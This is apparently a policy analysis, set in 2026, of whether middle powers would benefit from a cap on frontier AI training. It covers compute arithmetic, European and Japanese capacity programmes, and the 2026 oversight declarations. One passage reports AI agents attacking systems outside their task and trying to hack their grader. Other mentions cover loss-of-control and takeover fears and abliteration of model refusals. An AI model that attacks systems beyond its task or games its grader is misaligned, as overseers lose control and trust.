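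Buying stakes in AI companies has the same problem, because a contract with a company does not bind the Commerce Department. It is also expensive. At Anthropic's June valuation of over $900 billion, a 5 percent stake would cost about $45 billion, ten times Canada's private AI investment in 2025. It would also increase these countries' exposure to American technology shares, which already accounts for much of what they could lose from a halt.

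In theory, these countries' strongest source of leverage is their control of chipmaking inputs. Nobody can replace ASML quickly, and Japanese suppliers would be hard to replace too. But a country that restricted supplies would lose sales and face American retaliation, and it might have to act alone. In *Europe 2031*, the Dutch ask Japan and South Korea for help against Washington, and both make excuses. Countries that rely on American troops would find it especially hard to make a credible threat to turn to China. China does offer a limited fallback, because Kimi K2.7 could do the task that alarmed Washington. That is little evidence, though, of how it would compare on the rest of a bank's or a hospital's work.

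Wide adoption probably has the best record of the four. Foreign customers are a large part of the market, and Macron's warning about the value of American firms was aimed at their investors as much as at Trump. Adoption also pays for itself. But if the pressure fails, it leaves these countries more dependent, and Japan's experience suggests that officials can achieve as much by negotiating directly, since Tokyo had access to the preview model while European banks had none.

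A country that succeeds with the access strategy moves towards the first forecast, where its users have the most to lose from a halt. It gets better terms if one superpower wins, but the chance that someone loses control of the technology stays the same or rises, because under Forethought's plan, allies would help the US win the race.

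## Would a halt give them time to build their own capacity?

Better terms of access would leave the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan as customers. The argument's second premise offers them more: they could build what they lack while the leaders stand still. *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up. A two-year halt would more than double that time, but it would help Europe catch up only if the leaders actually stopped and Europe used the time to build.

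### Four kinds of capacity

Most people who talk about catching up mean training frontier models. Whether a halt would help with that depends almost entirely on how negotiators write the cap.

Owning the compute for inference takes land, power and chips, and a cap on training would not change how long a grid connection takes. A halt might make inference cheaper, which would help a Canadian hospital but hurt anyone who had just borrowed money to open a data centre in Ontario. Chip orders might also fall, so European buyers would wait less for theirs, but the chips would still be American. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) note in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that, in practice, computing power means processors produced by US companies.

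Firms can adopt existing models with or without a halt. A government that hopes a halt will speed up adoption should explain what has kept its firms from adopting AI so far, because halting training in California is unlikely to remove those obstacles.

The extra time would most clearly help with testing and regulating models. Evaluators often have only weeks with a new model before the next one arrives, while standards bodies take years to reach agreement. During a halt, a British or Japanese testing institute could study the same few models for two years, and the EU could write technical standards that still described the models on sale when the standards took effect. Testing is also cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute runs on about £66 million a year. The difficulty is access, because developers may keep the models that most need testing in-house, and a country without a developer has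 to ask to see them.

### Three ways to write the cap

Suppose the leader trains its largest models with 100 units of compute and the follower with 10, and the follower can triple its compute every year. Without a halt, if the leader also triples its compute every year, it has 900 units after two years and the follower has 90, so the gap is still tenfold.

A common cap at 100 units lets the follower catch up. Starting at 10 units and tripling each year, it reaches 30 after one year, 90 after two and 100 after about 2.1 years (10 × 3^2.1 ≈ 100). A common cap at 10 units holds the follower at its present level, while the leader goes on selling the model it trained with 100. If the agreement instead holds each country at its present level, the leader can keep training with 100 units and the follower with 10 for as long as the agreement lasts.

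| After two years | Leader's largest new run | Follower's largest new run | Leader's best model | Gap between best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 900 | 90 | 900 | Tenfold |
| Common cap at 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | About 1.1-fold |
| Common cap at 10 | 10 | 10 | 100, from before the halt | Tenfold |
| Each country stays at its present level | 100 | 10 | 100 | Tenfold |

A low common cap and a national freeze both lock in the leader's advantage because they stop followers as well. Ministers who complained in 2026 that a slowdown would protect the leaders were right about these two designs but wrong about a common cap set at the leader's level.

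A worldwide cap as low as 10²⁶ operations is a realistic possibility, and it would keep Mistral and Cohere below models that American companies had already trained. A higher cap is better for those trying to catch up, which puts them at odds with people who want a halt for safety and would like the cap as low as possible.

### What the example leaves out

Better algorithms gradually weaken the effect of a low cap. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After about 3.3 years, a run of 10 units would match the leader's old 100-unit model. Both countries could train such a model by then, so they would end up level. Under a national freeze they would never become level, because better algorithms would help both countries and the leader would always have ten times as much compute.

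That assumes the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does. If it learned each one a year late, it would still reach the cap of 100 units after 2.1 years, but its models would only match those the leader could train with 50. A twofold gap is still far better than a tenfold one. But once the leader could no longer train larger models, it would put its best researchers on algorithms, and they would have strong existing models to help them and enormous numbers of chips to run those models on. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to grow further if AI systems come to match top experts at AI research, which a cap on training would not prevent.

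Developers also have models that nobody outside has seen. A company that expects a halt has a strong incentive to finish its largest run first, and may not release the result. Suppose the leader secretly trained a model with 300 units before signing. If algorithms did not improve, the follower could never match it under a cap of 100. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year and the follower kept up with the methods, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year. It would then match the hidden model after 1.9 years, compared with 1.3 years for the 100-unit model it knew about. A follower would want the agreement to make every signatory declare what it had already trained.

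Followers can catch up faster by learning from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. American companies forbid the practice in their terms of service, but their models would stay on sale during a halt, and stronger ones would not replace them every few months. Distillation would stop helping a follower once it caught up, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

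A cap on the size of training runs would not stop the leader from building data centres for its customers, so the gap could return when the cap ended. If the leader's compute went on tripling while it trained at 100 units, it would have 900 on the day the cap ended and the follower would have 90, and the leader's next training run would restore the tenfold gap. The follower would have gained a team that had trained a large model, and a model about as good as the leader's best on the day of signing. Those would have been valuable in June, when the US order cut off Fable 5, but the follower would still be some way behind.

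A cap that rises in steps, like the one Finke describes, would make the gains last longer. If the cap stayed at 100 for two years and then tripled each year, the follower could stay at 90% of the cap, with 90 units when the cap was 100, 270 when it was 300, and 810 when it was 900. An agreement that stopped the growth of compute would cut the gains short, because the follower would have to stop building too.

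### How fast followers have caught up before

Chinese developers offer the best evidence on this because they publish many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can compare them with American ones. Abecassis and colleagues use Epoch AI's incomplete data on large computing clusters. In October 2025 the data showed the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the US, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 (the UK, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy).

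China therefore had a little over a fifth of the American total. If only compute mattered, and the leaders tripled theirs every year, Chinese developers would be about 17 months behind. Finke puts the gap at around seven months. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by more than six months overall and by about three months in some abilities. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the Chinese models as near-frontier and very cheap to obtain.

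The Chinese developers did this while the leaders were still advancing. If the leaders had stopped, the Chinese would probably have caught up within about a year, so a common cap at the American level would help China well before it helped Europe.

Europe, Canada and Japan cannot count on moving as fast as China, which has several strong developers in fierce competition and a home market that American models barely reach. Compute alone is not enough. Abecassis and colleagues noted that Meta had plenty of chips and data and still appeared to struggle to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. South Korea is a more useful comparison for a middle power. In 2025 it produced eight of the models that Epoch AI lists as notable, compared with 59 from the US and 35 from China. It produced four more in the first half of 2026. Brookings calls that striking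 given Korea's resources, but does not put the models on a par with the best American and Chinese ones.

A European company can download a cheap Chinese model and adapt it, and Brookings accepts that this weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that the supply will last, because they expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. Licences can also restrict use (Meta's Llama licences forbid most military applications). A halt would delay the end of open releases, since nobody could train a much larger model to release. It would also give the EU more time to build a fallback.

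### What they are building

The EU's largest project is its gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would mobilise €20 billion for them. When it opened the tender in July 2026, it was offering €10 billion in public money and hoping that companies would add €20 billion (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of this was committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues still expected five gigafactories by 2027. Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028, about when the envoy's 18 months run out.

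| | Money | Planned capacity | Dates | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private hoped for | Up to seven sites with at least 100,000 chips each | First sites around mid-2028 | Tender opened July 2026 |
| UK AI Research Resource | £2 billion for the wider AI plan | Twenty times the public AI compute of early 2025 | 2030 | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 chips, opened in 2025 |
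| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion over five years | A public supercomputer, support for private data centres, and cheaper access for researchers and small firms | Announced in 2024 | First award, C$240 million, went to Cohere |
| Japan's Noetra | Investment from 44 companies and organisations, with state backing | A cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Multimodal model around fiscal 2028, robotics model around fiscal 2030 | Research partners include Sony, Honda and SoftBank |

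Public compute in these programmes grows more slowly than the follower's in the example. McNeil reports that each gigafactory would be roughly four times as powerful as each of the EU's 19 present AI data centres, so seven of them would bring the total to about two and a half times today's. Even if they all opened in mid-2028, the total would grow about 1.6 times a year, and closing a tenfold gap at that rate would take five years. Britain's target of twenty times as much compute in five years works out at 1.8 times a year, which would close the same gap in almost four years. The private sector may move faster. Mistral's plan to increase its compute sixfold in a year would be much faster growth than the follower's in the example, though Brookings points out that Mistral also sells computing capacity to others and depends on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money.

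For training, the largest single machine matters more than the totals. Under the assumptions that gave nearly five months for Jupiter, Isambard-AI would need 21 months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips no faster than Jupiter's would need five weeks, or less with newer chips. Noetra's cluster would need about four months at Jupiter's speed per chip, and probably much less, since its Rubin chips are several generations newer. By 2028 Europe and Japan should therefore have machines that could train up to a cap of 10²⁶ without the extra time a halt would give them.

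The case for a halt with a higher cap depends on the cost of training clusters. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They extrapolated from past growth and urge caution about the figures, and other forecasters expect much larger sums. If seven gigafactories share €30 billion equally, each costs about $4.9 billion. Without a halt, a gigafactory that opened in 2028 would be about a quarter of the size of a leading cluster, measured by cost. If a halt had held the leaders' training at the 2026 scale, the same gigafactory would nearly match that scale.

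American companies spend far more and build much faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, which is more per day than Canada's whole five-year compute budget. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 chips running in Memphis 122 days after it started work, compared with about two years from tender to opening for the EU's first AI gigafactories. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the US price for power to open a year earlier. European sites already pay more for electricity, so a late one bears the cost of the delay as well.

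### Would they hurry?

A halt would help the EU build capacity only if it lacks time, and it may instead lack private investment. The EU's €20 billion for gigafactories was part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, most of it private. When Communications of the ACM asked how the fundraising was going, EU officials declined to discuss it, and an industry group that had pledged €150 billion gave no details. According to CFG, EU pension funds put 0.018 percent of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9 percent for American funds. CFG wants a unified European capital market to fix this, which it rates as very urgent, hard to carry out and politically unlikely. Governments have discussed the idea for years, and it isn't clear that two more years would help.

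A halt might even make the money harder to raise. Two-thirds of the gigafactory budget is supposed to come from companies that expect demand for AI to keep growing. If AI shares fell sharply when governments signed the agreement, those companies might delay investing. Politicians might also feel less urgency, since fear of falling behind has motivated most of the public funding so far. On the other hand, chips would probably get cheaper, and some researchers at American companies might look for other work if they could no longer train the largest models.

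Energy and talent are slower to change. Chatham House considers Canada's energy prospects good because of its cool climate, clean power and fairly cheap electricity. On talent, it describes how Google bought DeepMind, which Britain's universities had helped to produce, for around $500 million in 2014. Keeping such a company would have taken investors willing to outbid Google, and a halt would not provide such investors.

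In CFG's scenarios, much depends on the kind of halt. In the one where progress slows by itself, Europe closes the gap and open-weight models spread. In another, a serious incident leads governments to negotiate, and an unstable pause may follow in which some developers continue in secret. If AI begins to automate its own development, CFG thinks Europe could not build capacity fast enough to keep up and would need to have it already. A government that takes this possibility seriously has reason to want an early halt and to start building capacity before it.

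### Building it together

Abecassis and colleagues, 29 researchers and policy specialists including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, think no middle power could sustain a frontier programme by itself without something like a war economy. They propose a partnership whose members would pool money, compute, data and staff in a few core facilities and receive rights to the resulting models. A director with the authority to act without waiting for consensus would run it. The partnership would bet on reliability, which banks and hospitals might pay for, and on methods that depend less on scale, rather than try to match American spending. The proposal assumes several billion dollars for a frontier model by 2028 and tens of billions for infrastructure.

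*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes that mid-sized economies share the cost of training but run the finished models at home, so that each keeps control over sensitive uses. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on methods that let several centres train one model without moving their data.

The proposal relies heavily on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 work in or come from countries other than the US and China. That figure includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, so many of the 87 would have to move back, probably for less pay.

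Europe already has a small version of this. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines time on public supercomputers with private money in a non-profit laboratory. CFG had argued for this kind of structure because it protects researchers from commercial pressure to release models quickly. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start in the second quarter of 2027. At the blueprint's prices, €1 billion pays for about one leading training run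 in 2026 and a sixth of one in 2028. A halt would make the laboratory's budget go much further. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported the day after the launch that the French president was asking for more investment.

Nineteen EU countries have chosen a different target and plan to put over €10 billion into industrial AI, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). Brookings would go further. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the US or China across the board, and recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system. Even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, because it includes energy, chips and deployment as well as models. The most plausible European and national sources would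 provide only tens of billions. Brookings suggests filling part of the gap through public purchasing, since EU authorities already buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Noetra could be the first joint project.

Chatham House also regards fully homegrown AI as unrealistic for Britain, and finds that most middle powers pick particular uses of advanced AI instead of competing at the frontier. Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, another proposal for joint development, acknowledges that scale favours the largest companies at every stage, from data to deployment. These judgments assume that the frontier keeps moving. A common cap at the leaders' level would greatly change the cost of entry, but it would not fix expensive power, divided capital markets or disputes between EU member states. Brookings considers these disputes Europe's deeper problem, because governments compete over which country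 hosts the compute and whose company leads.

A halt would also leave these countries dependent on American chips. Tarkowski and Sieker warn that Europe could spend billions and reinforce its dependence. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a serious joint effort by attaching conditions to chip licences, or by using security ties to discourage countries from joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for an American-led public-private partnership between the US and its allies, which would ease the chip problem but leave the US in charge.

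Joint projects of this sort are slow even when they succeed. Airbus, the usual example, was founded in 1970 and took four years to get its first airliner into commercial service, even with government backing and airlines ready to buy. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud, had little capital and no single company responsible for a product, and after years of work on standards it had produced no rival to the American providers. A two-year halt would suit a partnership that already had its money, chips and staff on the day of signing, but EFAI, the nearest thing to one, has not opened yet.

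## How did they respond when a slowdown was proposed in 2026?

In September 2026 the head of an American frontier developer proposed slowing down, and several of his rivals agreed. Many governments of countries with little AI industry of their own asked for stronger oversight of the developers. None of their joint texts called for training smaller models or training more slowly, though this was an easy moment to do so if these countries naturally favor limits.

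### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose newest models Washington had kept from foreigners in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that appeared around 12 September, he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

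The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee are the precedent.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
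3. The US and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

The first of the three steps is oversight, and the other two would bring a slowdown. Amodei ruled out a halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In the essay, Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but does not itself cause one.

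Amodei also wrote that developers could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may have reassured readers in Washington, but to readers in Paris and Berlin it was close to an admission that the slowdown would keep Europe behind.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and added that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also agreed (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, did too, so the head of Britain's most important AI laboratory had backed a slowdown before the British government had taken a position.

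US President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown. On 19 September he promised to prevent the "destruction" of the AI industry and announced a new government "AI Force", according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. Any government that backed a slowdown after that would have been siding with Amodei against the White House.

### The first European replies

The companies responded first. In a statement, Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position and of pushing for rules that would favour them (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, Reuters, 18 September 2026). Mistral also said the risks had been clear for months. Ben Brooks, who runs public policy at Black Forest Labs, objected to "arbitrary thresholds" that would enforce a gap between the big laboratories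 and new entrants. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted to accelerate, even though the incident that had alarmed Amodei involved his company, but he endorsed the evaluators.

Politicians and officials were nearly as unenthusiastic. French finance minister Roland Lescure told Reuters that he could clearly see the Americans' self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Germany's digital ministry said stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI industry association, thought the debate was irrelevant for European firms because they first had to catch up. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen neither backed nor rejected a slowdown, but said the EU's AI rules put it in a position to shape the global effort to deal with the risks.

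The German ministry rejected a proposal that Amodei had not made, since he had ruled out stopping. Lescure's complaint is harder to dismiss, because whether it holds depends on whom a slowdown would cover. In the earlier example, the leader trains with 100 units of compute, the follower trains with 10, and both triple their compute every year. If a slowdown allowed the leader only to double while the follower went on tripling, the gap would shrink by a third each year and close after about 5.7 years. Lescure would be right if the same rule held everyone to doubling, because the gap would then stay tenfold for as long as the rule lasted.

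Amodei's second step concerns frontier companies in democratic countries. Mistral is probably below the usual threshold for a frontier developer today but might not be for long, so a French minister could not tell whether the step would apply to it. Either way, the second step would not cover a Chinese developer until the third step succeeded.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, objected instead that the plan was regulatory capture, because a few large companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. Without that exemption, American law might treat an agreement among rivals to delay better products as a cartel. Amodei did want governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which answers part of the objection, but until they do, each company picks its own.

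A slowdown had some support from businesspeople in Europe, though less than the headlines implied. In *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'*, a Fortune article, Forsdick (2026) reports on European technology leaders who joined the calls for one. They include the head of Anthropic's business in Britain and northern Europe and Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though the latter argued more for regulation than for a slower pace. Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer of the British advertising group WPP, did not expect anyone to agree to slow down.

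### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took the warnings more literally than the French or German ministers had. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He was already phoning other leaders. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

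Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the result on 21 September. It is short, and the Finnish president's office carries the full text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
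- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

All three are forms of oversight. Under the Call, crossing a capability threshold leads to a meeting, whereas under a cap like Finke's, training would have to stop at the threshold. The institutions needed for the two would overlap, since one that can verify what developers have trained could also check whether they respect a cap.

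The first request, for testing before deployment, would miss a model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use instead of releasing to customers. Amodei saw most of the danger in such models, because he worried about AI that helps to build better AI inside the companies. The evaluators in his plan would examine the training process as well as finished models, so on this point he had asked for closer oversight of his own industry than the governments did.

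The signatories also wanted to make sure that tighter oversight did not leave poorer and less advanced countries further behind in using AI. The June order, three months earlier, had given European and Canadian leaders an obvious reason to agree.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries joined the Call at its launch, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Carney, German chancellor Friedrich Merz, and von der Leyen for the European Commission. The leaders of eight of the EU's 27 members signed: Germany, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the other countries. Merz signed three days after Reuters reported that his digital ministry had dismissed a halt. The two positions are consistent, since nothing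 in the Call would stop or slow anyone's training.

The list of signatories stayed open. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, so at least one more country had apparently joined. The UK, France, Japan, the US, China and India had still not signed. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries that had.

### Carney's body, the Security Council and the G20

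According to Zeff and colleagues, Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, writes standards for banks and other financial firms, and reviews whether members have adopted them. It cannot force members to do anything, but they have made their banks hold much more capital than before because each country's regulators turned the standards into domestic law.

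Capital rules are limits, so a body on this model could in principle recommend a cap on training and leave governments to enforce it. No other 2026 proposal from a leader of the four economies came as close to limits, although "constraints" could also mean safety standards. The body would depend on Washington much as the financial board does, because a standard that American regulators ignored would not reach the companies that matter.

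France asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Forsdick reports that Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September about AI that escapes human control. The Council is the one international body that could impose a binding rule on every country, but the US and China can each veto its resolutions. The briefing put the subject on the agenda but did not commit anyone to oversight, a slowdown or a cap.

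According to Stanciuc, British prime minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement in a third forum, the G20, during the UK's coming presidency. The G20 has an advantage over the Norwegian and Finnish Call because the US, China and India are all members, but it works by consensus, so any of them could water down the text. In Stanciuc's report, Burnham did not say whether the agreement would contain limits. A few days earlier, King Charles had hosted technology and AI leaders in Scotland to discuss the risks.

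The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with AI security as one of two subjects. The meeting ended with a statement on frontier AI, issued by the chairing country on its own responsibility. *G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) reports that the options included a high-level group of experts. The group was still only an option, and it was again a form of oversight.

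### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and AI companies in Paris, and a group of them signed a declaration. The declaration is more detailed than the Call and describes the Call and the Security Council meeting as groundwork. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets out three commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. A country with a testing institute but no frontier developer could then compare its results with others' and would not have to repeat every test.

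The second concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This partly closes the gap in the Call. Governments recognised that the law must make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique that edits a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. At the same time, they acknowledged the importance of keeping the benefits of open-weight models, which Mistral and Black Forest Labs both publish.

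Under the third commitment, signatories will share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for this would help.

The Paris declaration is about oversight throughout, and its passage on shutdowns is the closest it comes to a limit. That passage covers the ability to shut systems down but includes no agreement on when to use it. The signatories cite the Frontier Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which went further. Companies that joined those commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The Paris declaration has no equivalent promise.

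The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Few of these standards are law, so the promise currently requires little of a British or Canadian developer. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Canadian prime minister's office, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands on 9 November and noted that the list was being updated. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one add verification. A cap would need verification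 most, though here the word refers to oversight.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Hugging Face signed the declaration in November. Three of the European companies that had objected to a slowdown and to thresholds in September therefore signed alongside Anthropic. The declaration contained neither measure. Google, which has the most important laboratory in Britain, does not appear on either list, nor do Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

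The German government and the European Commission had joined the Call but were not on the lists. France, the UK and Japan had stayed out of the Call but joined in Paris. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed both.

In the same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The first three are oversight and the last two are a slowdown, this time with legal force. Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He noted that the White House had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators and had set up an incident hotline with China. The US government had thus moved somewhat on oversight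 since June, but no government among the four economies adopted the speed limits as its own proposal.

### Japan

Japan said little publicly about Amodei's essay, so its position must be inferred from what its leaders said before and after it. In early June the digital minister warned that Japan had to press ahead with AI development or become an "AI colony", according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026). Later that month the government published a draft revision of its basic plan for AI, only about six months after adopting the first version. The draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, such as cyberattacks by models like Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

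Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the Paris meeting online. She named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges, called international cooperation essential, and wanted countries to discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. She also said Japan aims to host an AI summit soon, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

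Sources disagree on whether Japan's prime minister signed the final document. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that she had called for more safety but had not signed. The Dutch government had listed Japan as a signatory the day before. Ziegler most likely relied on the first list, which did not yet include Japan or the UK. A government is also unlikely to list another government as a signatory by mistake and leave the error uncorrected, so Japan probably did sign.

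Two weeks later, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that Japan's government will declare the aim of becoming the leading AI nation after the US and China when it revises its three main national security documents at the end of the year. The documents will call for less reliance on other countries' AI and heavy investment in automated driving and in AI that controls machines. They will also set the goal of a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to others. A government council has begun work on loosening rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

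A worldwide halt with a high common cap might help Japan reach third place, for the reasons given in the last section, but nothing in these statements suggests that the Japanese government sees it that way. Japan has backed cooperation on AI risks since 2023, when it started the Hiroshima process as chair of the G7. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Japan treats this cooperation as compatible with developing AI faster.

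### Where the four governments stand

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November | Slowdown or cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Signed by the Commission and eight member states at launch | Signed by France, Finland and the Netherlands; not by the Commission or Germany | French finance minister suspicious of a slowdown; German digital ministry calls a halt unrealistic |
| UK | Not at launch | Signed | Seeks a global agreement through the G20, without saying publicly that it should contain either |
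| Canada | Signed | Signed | Carney's proposed body would help set "norms and constraints" |
| Japan | Not at launch | Signed, according to the Dutch government | Wants to manage risks and promote innovation together; aims to be third in AI |

Canada has been the most consistent supporter of international oversight. It joined every initiative open to it and proposed one of its own. Cohere also signed in Paris.

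The EU has no single position. The Commission answers most questions about AI by pointing to the AI Act, which already gives it binding powers over developers that sell in Europe. Positions differ even within the French government. The finance minister dismissed the call for a slowdown in September, President Macron gathered signatures for oversight in November, and by early December Macron was urging Europe to invest in AI faster. Macron can want all three, because oversight of American models does not conflict with more money for French ones. A cap low enough to stop Mistral's next model would conflict with both his view and the finance minister's.

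Britain has become more willing to sign international statements on AI. In February 2025 the government refused to join the declaration of the Paris AI summit, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. This time Britain was on the list of signatories within a day. Three days after the meeting it agreed a further statement with Norway, the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers compute, defence, AI security and international governance. Combining compute and defence with security in one document is typical of all four governments, which want both more AI capacity and more control over AI and see no need to choose between them.

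### What the public thinks

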